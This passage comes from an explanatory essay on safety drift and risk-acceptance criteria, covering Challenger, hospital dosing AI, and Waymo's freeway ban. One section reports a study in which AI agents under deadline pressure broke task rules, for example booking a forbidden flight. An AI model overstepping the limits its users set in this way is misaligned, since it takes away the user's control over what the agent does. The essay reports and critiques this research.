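The hospital's risk was one injury in 20,000 recommendations, assuming pharmacists stop nine in ten overdoses. If there are 5,000 recommendations a year, the hospital should expect one injury every four years, and about 78 per cent of years would pass without any. If the pharmacists become less careful and stop only eight in ten, the risk doubles, but 61 per cent of years would still be free of injuries.

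A year without injuries is weak evidence that the safety checks are still working. If managers take it as proof that the checks are stricter than necessary, they may cut them further, and if the next year also passes without injuries, those cuts will seem justified.

Having several safeguards can hide the problem. Rasmussen points out that when one of them lapses, nothing visible happens, because the others still prevent the accident. Suppose the ward also starts doing blood tests too late to reverse any overdose. That change alone would double the risk. Combined with the less careful pharmacists, it would quadruple the risk to one injury in 5,000, but the staff in the ward and the pharmacy may each know only about their own shortcut.

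Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. Separate groups had added heavy equipment to the ship, overloaded it with cargo and passengers, and put its crew under time pressure. None of them could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

Widening the margin may not stop the drift, because people may adapt to that too. Rasmussen cites research in which drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes. He preferred to make the limit visible and give people practice working near it, since a large margin that erodes unpredictably may be more dangerous than a small one that everyone understands.

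### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Rasmussen's model explains why work moves toward danger, but not why experts who see a warning sign come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why this happened with the space shuttle Challenger, and she called the process the normalization of deviance.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch them. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. As evidence of damage grew, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable instead of grounding the shuttle. At one stage managers argued that erosion would reach 0.090 inches at worst and that a ring could still seal at 0.095,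 a margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests raised the 0.095 figure to 0.125.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why this seemed reasonable at the time. A shuttle flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some unusual damage as unlikely to happen again. When damage became frequent, they took the repetition as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

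Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, so nobody was hiding the problem. But senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis, so each review tended to confirm the engineers' judgement. Staff also believed that if they followed all the rules, they had done everything possible for safety.

In practical drift, people gradually stop following the written rules. The term comes from Snook's *Friendly Fire*, a study of an accident in April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no single culprit. Snook partly blames a "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

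The three ideas can apply to the same accident, but an investigator would look for different evidence under each. Rasmussen's model is about the pressures on people's work, Vaughan's about changes in what they regard as normal, and Snook's about the gap between their instructions and what they do. A hospital that only audits whether staff follow procedures might detect practical drift but miss a problem like NASA's, where the accepted standard had changed.

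### How a safety case stops being true

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses "practical drift" more broadly, for any departure in operation from the approved level of risk. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. The danger is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

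Before a neural-network system for taxiing aircraft goes into use, its developers write a safety case that relies on several safeguards. Software monitors the system, backups take over if the neural network or the controller fails, and emergency brakes stop the aircraft if it strays too far from the centreline. The target is at most one runway departure in a million taxi operations.

The operator then wants to move aircraft off the runway faster. On wide runways in clear, dry weather, it lets the neural network stay in control for longer before a backup takes over, or allows the aircraft to stray further from the centreline. The aircraft now enters states that the safety case had ruled out, so some of the safety case's claims are false. But traffic moves faster and no aircraft veers off the runway, so nobody regards these states as violations. The operator may then loosen another safeguard,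 and each month without an accident makes the growing risk harder to see.

Counting runway departures would reveal the change too late. An airport with 300 taxi operations a day would take about nine years to reach a million. Even if departures became ten times as likely as the target allows, there would be a 37 per cent chance of none in the first 100,000 operations, or about eleven months.

Denney and Pai therefore propose tracking each safeguard as well as the final harm. The operator could count how often the neural network fails to hand over control when it should, and set a limit on such failures over a fixed number of operations. The operator can then detect a weakened safeguard while the others are still preventing accidents.

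A looser safeguard may still leave an acceptable level of risk, for example on a wide, dry runway. Denney and Pai want their method to help identify such cases. But someone should reassess the risk and update the safety case before relying on it again.

### Five kinds of change in a deployed AI system

An AI system's risk can drift because of changes in the model, its data, how much users rely on it, their workload, or what they use it for.

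An updated model can be more accurate on average and still remove a safeguard. Suppose the old heparin model left the dose blank when a patient's weight was missing, while the new one estimates the weight. More patients now get a correct recommendation immediately, but nurses no longer see the blank field that prompted them to weigh the patient.

A system's own effects can change its data. Dobbe describes models that predict where crime will occur. If police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and developers may use those arrests to retrain the model. The new version can then lead police to send still more officers to the same places, even if crime there has not risen.

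Users may also come to rely on a system more than its designers intended. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when the car, with Autopilot switched on, hit a truck crossing the road. According to Dobbe, US investigators found that Autopilot's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Autopilot was also not designed to recognise a truck crossing the car's path. The case shows that overreliance can be dangerous, but one crash cannot show whether the driver had come to rely on Autopilot more over time.

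A heavier workload can weaken a check even when staff remain skilled and careful. Suppose a pharmacist catches 90 per cent of overdoses when there is time to check every order properly. At three minutes an order, the pharmacist can check 160 orders in an eight-hour day, which is enough if the hospital sends 120. If the hospital adds a second ward, the orders double to 240 and the 80 beyond the pharmacist's capacity go through unchecked, the pharmacist stops only 60 per cent of overdoses. The share missed rises from 10 to 40 per cent, so a patient's risk of injury rises fourfold.

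The scope of use can widen without anyone approving it. Suppose a public office buys a model to summarise benefit claims, and in 2 per cent of files the summary leaves out a document that proves the claimant is eligible. Caseworkers still read the files and notice 95 per cent of these omissions, so out of 10,000 claims a year, 10 people wrongly lose their benefits. Over time, caseworkers start asking the model whether a file contains the necessary proof, and they stop opening the file when it answers no. If the model overlooks the same documents, 200 people a year will wrongly lose their benefits. The office now relies on the model to check for proof, but its only evidence of safety comes from using the model to summarise.

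Managers can find this drift hard to see. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, proposes that caveats can disappear as analysis passes through AI systems and staff to the person who authorises a decision. A caseworker may know that the model sometimes overlooks documents, while the manager sees only "no proof of eligibility". Hill has not tested this theory, but an office could test it by checking how many caveats in a sample of files reach the manager.

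### Early signs and how they mislead

Rasmussen warns that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Organisations can measure several possible signs of drift, but each has more than one explanation.

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers reject 36 of them. A year later, they reject 18 of every 1,000. If the model has improved and now makes 20 errors, reviewers are still catching nine in ten, and two get through. If it still makes 40 errors, 22 get through. The override rate is 1.8 per cent in both cases, so to tell them apart, the organisation could have someone independently recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted.

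Review time is just as ambiguous. Reviewers who used to spend a minute on each case and now spend 20 seconds may have stopped checking or may have become quicker with practice. A long review may only mean that someone left the screen open. Comparing review times for easy and difficult cases is more informative, because a reviewer who spends the same few seconds on both is probably not examining the difficult ones.

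A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. Reports of near misses may rise because the system has become more dangerous or because the hospital has made reporting easier. They may fall because staff are too busy to report, as with the pharmacists whose form took ten minutes. People can also misread a near miss as good news. At NASA, people took each eroded O-ring that still sealed its joint as a sign that some margin remained.

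A search for patterns in failures also needs to include the occasions when nothing went wrong. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of past flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found that damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. A hospital could make the same mistake if it looked only at its overdoses and never compared how often they happened across all night shifts and all day shifts.

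Even a list of unresolved problems can be wrong. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still working on a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, told the commission he did so because he "was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the system listed the problem as closed. A NASA manager later said the entry was an error.

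### Pressure on AI agents

AI agents may also break rules when they cannot finish a task within them. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, propose a theory of how this happens. In simplified form, the pressure on an agent is

P = σ(M × W / r),

where W is the work still to do, r is the time or number of steps left, M is a multiplier for the user's urgency, and σ describes how sensitive the model is to pressure. The agent breaks a rule when P exceeds the weight it gives to safety. The researchers describe the equations as conceptual and do not intend them for calculating when a real agent will fail.

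The researchers tested part of the theory by giving agents tasks under low and high pressure. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception. GPT-4o followed 71 per cent of the rules under low pressure and 55 per cent under high pressure, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69 to 47 per cent. When the researchers hid signals of urgency from the part of the agent that makes plans, Gemini's drop shrank from 22 to 13 percentage points, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 17 to 15.

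These results show that pressure can make some older models break more rules. The experiment compared only two levels of pressure, so it does not show that pressure builds up gradually or that agents fail at a particular threshold. Some of the travel rules, such as a ban on eating at the same restaurant twice, also had little to do with safety.

Jiang and colleagues' equation does not support their prediction that pressure must rise sharply as an agent runs out of steps, even when everything goes smoothly. An agent that needs 10 steps and has 12 starts with a ratio of steps needed to steps left of 0.83. After eight successful steps, it needs two and has four, so the ratio has fallen to 0.5. Under the equation, pressure rises only if the agent falls behind. The theory also covers single tasks, so it cannot yet explain how an organisation's use of agents might drift over months.

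### Whether drift can predict an accident

Every workplace makes small compromises, so an investigator can find years of them after any accident. Rasmussen himself says that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly. If a hospital trims its checks, managers will call it efficiency as long as no patient suffers, but investigators may call the same decision drift if a patient dies. Because the idea of drift fits every accident in hindsight, it gives a hospital no way to tell which of its shortcuts are dangerous.

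A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the movement toward the limit. This shows that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not that real organisations behave as he assumed.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is better evidence. Vaughan had published her analysis of Challenger seven years earlier. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept the strikes, much as it had accepted O-ring damage. The Challenger commission had also called for a safety office with direct authority over all safety work, but NASA set up the office and never gave it that authority. Columbia's investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. However, Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff, and the investigators used her research for their comparison, so their finding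 was not an independent test of her analysis.

To make the theory predictive, researchers would have to specify the pressure, the safeguard and the measure in advance, then follow organisations whether or not they have accidents. For example, they could predict that if the number of orders per pharmacist rises by half, pharmacists will catch fewer planted overdose orders six months later, with no such decline in hospitals where workloads stay steady. If the catch rate fell equally in both groups, workload would not explain the decline. Researchers would also need to check whether the hospitals with the largest declines later injured more patients. Because injuries are rare, that could take hundreds of hospitals and several years.

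## Rules for judging a risk acceptable

A hospital or a regulator needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable before it can tell whether a system has drifted too far. Engineers use several kinds of rule, and the same system can pass one and fail another. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses the risk. An organisation that chooses after seeing the risk estimate can pick whichever rule its system passes. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar when it disliked a test result and changed an assumption.

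### Fixed limits

The simplest rule is a fixed risk threshold. For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects any failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this number by working backwards. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and shared out the total:

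10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Test flights could not confirm such a rate. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without the failure, or more than 800 years for 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day. Engineers rely on the design instead. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

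That argument is hard to make for a neural network, because two copies of a model will make the same mistake on the same image. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they pass tests. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rely mostly on tests of the finished model. A few thousand test prompts alone are little evidence that a model meets a limit of one in a billion.

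Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets its limits per person. In guidance on nuclear power stations first issued in 1988, it treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, whatever the benefits, and called a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is "tolerable", which means that people put up with it for some benefit, provided that the operator keeps reducing it where practicable.

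The hospital's dosing software injures one patient per 20,000 recommendations. If a patient receives 20 recommendations a year and one injury in ten is fatal, that patient's yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000, which is the upper limit. At the clinic without a pharmacist, it is 1 in 500. A hospital that used the HSE's bands would be applying them to people they were not written for, since patients accept some danger in the hope of getting better. But the calculation still shows that a limit per recommendation is not enough, because a patient who needs twice as many recommendations runs twice the risk from the same software.

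Fixed limits are clear, and a company cannot justify exceeding one by arguing that compliance is too expensive. But fixed limits go out of date. The figure of 1 in 10,000 was close to the average Briton's yearly chance of dying on the roads in the late 1980s. By the early 2020s that chance had fallen to about 1 in 40,000, so a regulator making the same comparison today would choose a stricter limit.

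### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must do more than stay under a limit. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The duty applies at every level of risk, although the HSE seldom demands more once a risk is broadly acceptable. Under a 1949 court ruling, Edwards v National Coal Board, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. The employer must therefore adopt the precaution unless

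C > d × B,

where C is the cost, B is the value of the harm prevented, and d is a disproportion factor greater than 1.

Suppose a group of hospitals could pay £300,000 a year for pharmacists to recheck an AI system's doses at night. The checks would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, or one every 20 years. British government departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is £100,000 a year, a third of the cost. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the hospitals would not hire the pharmacists.

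Under ALARP, the answer depends on d. The HSE has never fixed a value, but at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, officials used a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Whether a risk counts as high depends on how many people share it. If the checks would remove practically all of the risk, the two extremes look like this:

| Patients who share the risk | Each patient's yearly risk of death | Deaths prevented a year | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor | Must the hospitals pay? |
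|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 | No |

The same money saves the same number of lives in both rows, so anyone who thinks only the number of deaths matters will find it inconsistent to treat them differently. The defence is that each of the 500 patients carries a hundred times as much risk as each person in the other row, and that it is unfair to leave so much risk on a few people when the employer could remove it. ALARP is therefore partly a rule about fairness, although it looks like a comparison of costs and benefits.

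The rule does trade losses against costs, as Kroll and colleagues object, but the factor favours safety, and the employer has to justify refusing a precaution. A more practical difficulty with AI is that a hospital knows what a pharmacist costs but rarely knows how many deaths the pharmacist would prevent. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.25 deaths a year, the cost could be anywhere from 15 times the benefit to about half of it, and the hospital could justify either decision. What counts as "reasonably practicable" also depends partly on an industry's normal precautions, which may be poor in a young industry.

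The wording of the EU's AI Act is stricter. Providers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and that clause does not mention cost.

### Comparison with what already exists

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must carry no more total risk than a comparable existing one. Because only the total matters, a new metro line may have more accidents at its doors if a large enough drop in accidents on its tracks makes up for them. People can apply the rule without agreeing on an absolute limit for risk or a price for a life.

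The car industry's version is "better than a human driver", which specialists call a positive risk balance. In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed that authorities should license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept this condition as necessary but not sufficient. They note that proposals for how much better than human drivers the cars should be vary widely. One influential report popularised the idea of deploying cars once they are 10 per cent better than people. A survey-based study suggested that the public might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only a hundredfold improvement.

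Whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver depends on the driver and the road used for comparison. In talk slides, Koopman (2024) notes that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times better than a 16-year-old, and that deaths per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between US states. Koopman and Widen add that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate of the safest. A car four times safer than the average driver may therefore be no safer than a sober, experienced driver on a good road.

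The vehicle also affects the comparison. Suppose people have 10 crashes per million miles in older cars and 8 in new cars with automatic emergency braking, while a computer driver has 9 in the same new cars. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 10 per cent fewer crashes than the average car, even though its customers would be safer driving the new car themselves. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis estimating that early users of one automation feature had an 11 per cent higher crash rate with the feature on than off.

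Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has published the most detailed comparison of this kind. Between its launch and June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It takes the human figure from the same areas, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without such adjustments the comparison could easily mislead, since the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

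The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) independently supports the result. It uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though on little data.

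The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a weakness in the study. Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to get hurt. That probably explains part of the gap in injuries, but it cannot explain why Waymo's own figures show 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Koopman and Widen give an American average of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, we would expect fewer than four deaths if humans had driven Waymo's total distance.

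The same results drew opposite complaints about the baseline. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog USA (2026) considered the human standard far too low. Both complaints point to the same weakness in GAMAB. People have put up with the existing level of risk, perhaps because they had no alternative, and that does not mean they find it acceptable.

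### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk without it.

Measuring the risk a product adds to a baseline is sensible when the harm could happen anyway. A chatbot that warns which household cleaners produce a toxic gas adds little danger if the same warning is on the bottle. The measure becomes problematic when the baseline includes earlier versions of the product or similar products from other companies.

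A software supplier might promise that no update will raise the rate of injuries by more than 5 per cent over the version before it. If 20 updates each raise the rate by the full 5 per cent, it rises by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. The hospital's one injury in 20,000 recommendations becomes one in about 7,500, even though every update met the supplier's promise. The same can happen across a market if each company compares its new product with what its rivals already sell, a practice that some developers of the most capable AI models have adopted. A buyer can prevent this by also comparing each version with the original, or by setting a fixed limit on the total.

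Total risk can also rise while the rate of harm falls, if people use the system more or switch to it from something safer. Koopman and Widen observe that public transport is much safer than driving, so robotaxis could increase deaths by drawing passengers away from it. For example, if buses cause 1 injury over a given passenger distance, human-driven cars 10 and robotaxis 3, a passenger who switches from a car to a robotaxi over that distance avoids 7 injuries, and one who switches from the bus adds 2. Total injuries then rise if more than about 78 per cent of robotaxi passengers used to take the bus.

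### Putting a price on harm

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst values all the effects of a decision in money and recommends going ahead if the benefits exceed the costs. Unlike a fixed limit, this method includes the good a system does, such as helping a hospital treat patients sooner.

The price of a death comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of about $13 million, based largely on studies of the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. At that price, preventing 0.05 deaths a year with night pharmacists is worth $650,000. This is well above their cost of around $400,000, so they would pass the plain cost-benefit test in America even though they failed it in Britain.

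The result can also depend on when lives are lost and saved. Some supporters of self-driving cars argue for early release because the cars will improve with experience and save more lives later. Suppose early release costs 100 extra lives now and has a one in five chance of saving 1,000 lives in ten years. The expected saving is 200 lives. If the analyst discounts future lives by 5 per cent a year, those 200 count as 123 today, which is more than the 100 lost, so the release goes ahead. At 8 per cent they count as only 93, so it does not. Koopman and Widen raise the discount rate as a problem, along with the ethics of endangering today's road users to benefit future ones.

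Rights are even harder to fit into a cost-benefit analysis. A benefits office might save €3 million a year with a model that wrongly cuts off 200 families, each of which loses €10,000. Even after subtracting the families' losses, the gain is €1 million. Most people would still say that the office may not take a family's income without a fair hearing just because taxpayers gain more than the family loses. An analyst could raise the price put on each wrongful decision until the total turned negative, but would then be choosing the price to fit the belief that the policy is wrong. Once the office has accepted the duty to give a fair hearing, cost-benefit analysis is still useful for deciding how to provide one, because hearings cost money and some ways of providing them work better than others.

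The method also fails for extreme harms. A slide in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) multiplies a near-zero probability by a catastrophic consequence and gives the answer as three question marks. At £2 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost £16 quadrillion. Preventing them is worth £16 billion a year if their yearly probability is one in a million, but only £16 million if it is one in a billion. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell those two probabilities apart. The £2 million figure is also based on what people pay to avoid tiny risks, and was never meant to value the death of everyone.

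### Constraints that hold whatever the average

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the car industry's definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too weak. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) compares it to calling food edible just because it contains no poison. In Koopman's view, the phrase has come to mean that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled.

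Koopman and Widen propose that a system is acceptable when it meets all of its safety constraints, and when a safety case shows this. A constraint is any limit that the people affected place on the system's risk or on other aspects of it. A positive risk balance can be one constraint among several. In symbols, the system must satisfy

R ≤ L, and rₖ ≤ Lₖ for every group k,

where R is the total risk, rₖ is the risk to one group, such as pedestrians, and L and Lₖ are the limits. It must also obey rules of conduct, such as stopping at stop signs.

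One example is a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In one city, annual deaths might fall from 80 to 10 among people in cars and rise from 20 to 40 among pedestrians. The new system passes GAMAB because total deaths fall from 100 to 50, and it would pass most cost-benefit tests. But a 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no group be made worse off, and the system fails that constraint.

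Rules of conduct can matter even when breaking them does no measurable harm. One company had to recall a driving system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen argue that the system would have been unacceptable even if a study had shown that rolling through prevented rear-end collisions. They also think companies should watch where problems occur. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Some concentration there is unsurprising, because the area is also one of the busiest for emergency calls.

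Constraints can lead to more deaths overall. If the city rejects the new system, 100 people die each year instead of 50, and most of the additional 50 are people in cars who did nothing to endanger pedestrians. The city could reasonably insist that the manufacturer fix the problem first, but that demand is harder to justify if the fix takes ten years.

A constraint usually cannot mean "never" either. A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will eventually break every rule of the road, as human drivers do, so a regulator has to decide how often is too often. The constraint then becomes a risk threshold for one kind of event or one group of people. The existing definition could include such thresholds, because ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk according to society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen concede that people could reinterpret the definition more broadly, but they want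 new wording because they expect companies to choose whichever reading is cheapest to comply with, which seems a fair prediction.

### Waymo and the California freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Sataua's *Waymo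 says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that the company also paused freeway rides in the rest of the country.

Waymo's public case rests on comparison with human drivers, and by that standard its record is very good. The DMV did not claim that the cars crash more than people do; it applied a constraint that they must stay out of active construction zones. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault, so a further fall in the crash rate would not be enough.

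The 82 per cent figure could not have settled the matter, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. Crash counts are also slow to reveal this kind of danger, just as an airport would wait years for enough runway departures to reveal a weakened safeguard. A car among road workers is a hazard even before it hits anyone. The workers also gain nothing from the ride, so a good average for passengers and pedestrians does little for them.

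Waymo's website says that the crash figures do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough". The company decides that before each release through a safety case, which must show the absence of unreasonable risk. The incursions therefore give more reason to doubt the safety case than the crash figures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, in the DMV's view, the problem had recurred despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

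People drive into construction zones too, and no state bans all human drivers for it. If passengers switch to human-driven cars, and if Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as on city streets, the ban will cause more injuries. The DMV's public statement included no estimate of this effect.

There is good reason to treat Waymo's fleet differently, though, because all its cars use the same driving software. A state can suspend one bad driver, but a fault in one Waymo car is probably a fault in all of them. Three cars entering the same closure suggests a shared flaw, although a badly marked closure could also confuse several drivers.

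Public opinion may follow neither rule. Koopman suggests that people judge each robotaxi crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. This hypothesis is untested, but it would explain why a video of a car trying to get past the highway patrol spread more widely than a table of crash rates.

### Adding up separate risks

Each of these rules requires deciding which risks to add together. Under ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen describe it, car makers generally examine hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not require them to calculate the total risk. Under UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, risk is assessed for the whole vehicle, and the standard strongly recommends adding up the risks from individual hazards.

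The difference is large when a system faces many rare dangers. A car might face 10,000 unusual situations, such as a fallen power line or a worker in an unfamiliar uniform, each of which leads it to cause a serious injury once in ten billion miles. Each danger looks negligible alone, but together they would cause one serious injury per million miles, nearly five times the human rate of 0.21 that Waymo uses as its benchmark. The aviation rule avoids this by dividing up the total risk in advance, but that works only if engineers know roughly how many dangers there are. Nobody can list all the dangers for a car on public roads or a chatbot that people can ask anything.

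Even a correct total of expected deaths doesn't show whether they would happen separately or all at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash each year, which gives one expected death. If the crashes are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is about one in ten million. If the whole risk instead comes from a software update that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a fatal crash in every car, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand deaths. Under the HSE's separate limit for disasters, an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The fleet with independent crashes would meet that limit, but the one with the faulty update would not.

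Risks also add up for the person exposed to them. A German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among older children. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, summarises the idea as a system having a minimal effect on a person's overall risk. In railway engineering, the usual limit for each new system is 1 in 100,000 a year, a twentieth of the natural rate. Exposure to 20 systems that each just met the limit would double a child's natural risk of death, and exposure to 40 would triple it. To hold the total steady, a regulator would have to tighten the limit for each system as the number of systems grew.

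## Who decides what is acceptable, and for whom

An engineer can test whether a dosing model keeps a patient's yearly risk of death below 1 in 10,000, but no test can show that this is the right limit. Somebody chose it, just as somebody chose the monetary value assigned to a death or which human drivers a robotaxi must be safer than. Habli calls acceptability "a complex social notion not a technical one".

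The argument for this view is that a technology's risks often fall on different people from its benefits, and no measurement can settle whether that division is fair. Somebody therefore has to decide, and because the decision binds other people, whoever makes it needs standing, meaning a recognised right to decide on their behalf.

Sometimes the person who bears a risk also gets the benefit, as when a patient chooses the more dangerous of two drugs because it works better. If the patient understands the choice, nobody else has to judge whether it is fair. But many people are exposed to AI they never chose, such as road workers near cars that use it and families whose welfare claims it flags.

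Whoever decides what risk is acceptable needs standing, meaning the right to make that decision for others. The public need not decide directly; a regulator can have standing because an elected parliament gave it the job. Technical knowledge alone is not enough, because knowing how large a risk is does not give anyone the right to impose it. If no one else sets a limit, the company that releases the product sets one for everybody.

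The most disputed part of the argument is the claim that measurement cannot settle what risk is acceptable. One of the founders of risk research thought statistics could at least show what risks society already accepts.

### Starr's attempt to measure acceptance

In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk," published in *Science* in 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, assumed that society reaches a reasonable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, and that accident records therefore show which risks people accept. In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Otway and Cohen examined the relationships Starr drew from those records.

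Starr plotted the death rate of activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity against an estimate of their benefit in money. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit:

R ∝ B³,

where R is the risk of death and B is the benefit. If an activity became twice as valuable, people would accept eight times the risk.

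Suppose drivers accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from a driving feature they switch on themselves. By Starr's ratio, the limit for pedestrians, who did not choose the feature, would be 1 in 10 million for the same benefit. A manufacturer that applied one limit to both groups would ignore a distinction most people make.

Starr knew that deaths were only one of the harms to society and treated them as a starting point. A more serious problem, which also weakens GAMAB, is that people may put up with a risk they do not find acceptable. Accident records could show acceptance only if people knew the risks and could refuse them, which is not true of a miner in a town with no other jobs or a smoker whom the tobacco company misled. Even a risk that people knowingly and freely accepted in the past may have been unfair.

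In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues compared Starr's method with its main rivals, including professional judgement and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. They concluded that none of these approaches could avoid value judgements, and that none was good enough to use alone.

They also pointed out that people accept an option, with its risks, costs and benefits, rather than a risk by itself, and they accept it because it seems better than the alternatives. A dosing model that injures one patient per 20,000 recommendations may be acceptable if doctors working by hand injure one in 10,000. It is much harder to accept if another vendor's model costs the same and injures one in 40,000.

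Whoever draws up the list of options strongly influences the result. If a hospital's managers ask staff to choose between a new model and the old paper system, staff may accept the model. They might choose differently if the list also included the model with a second pharmacist.

### Why the public and experts rank risks differently

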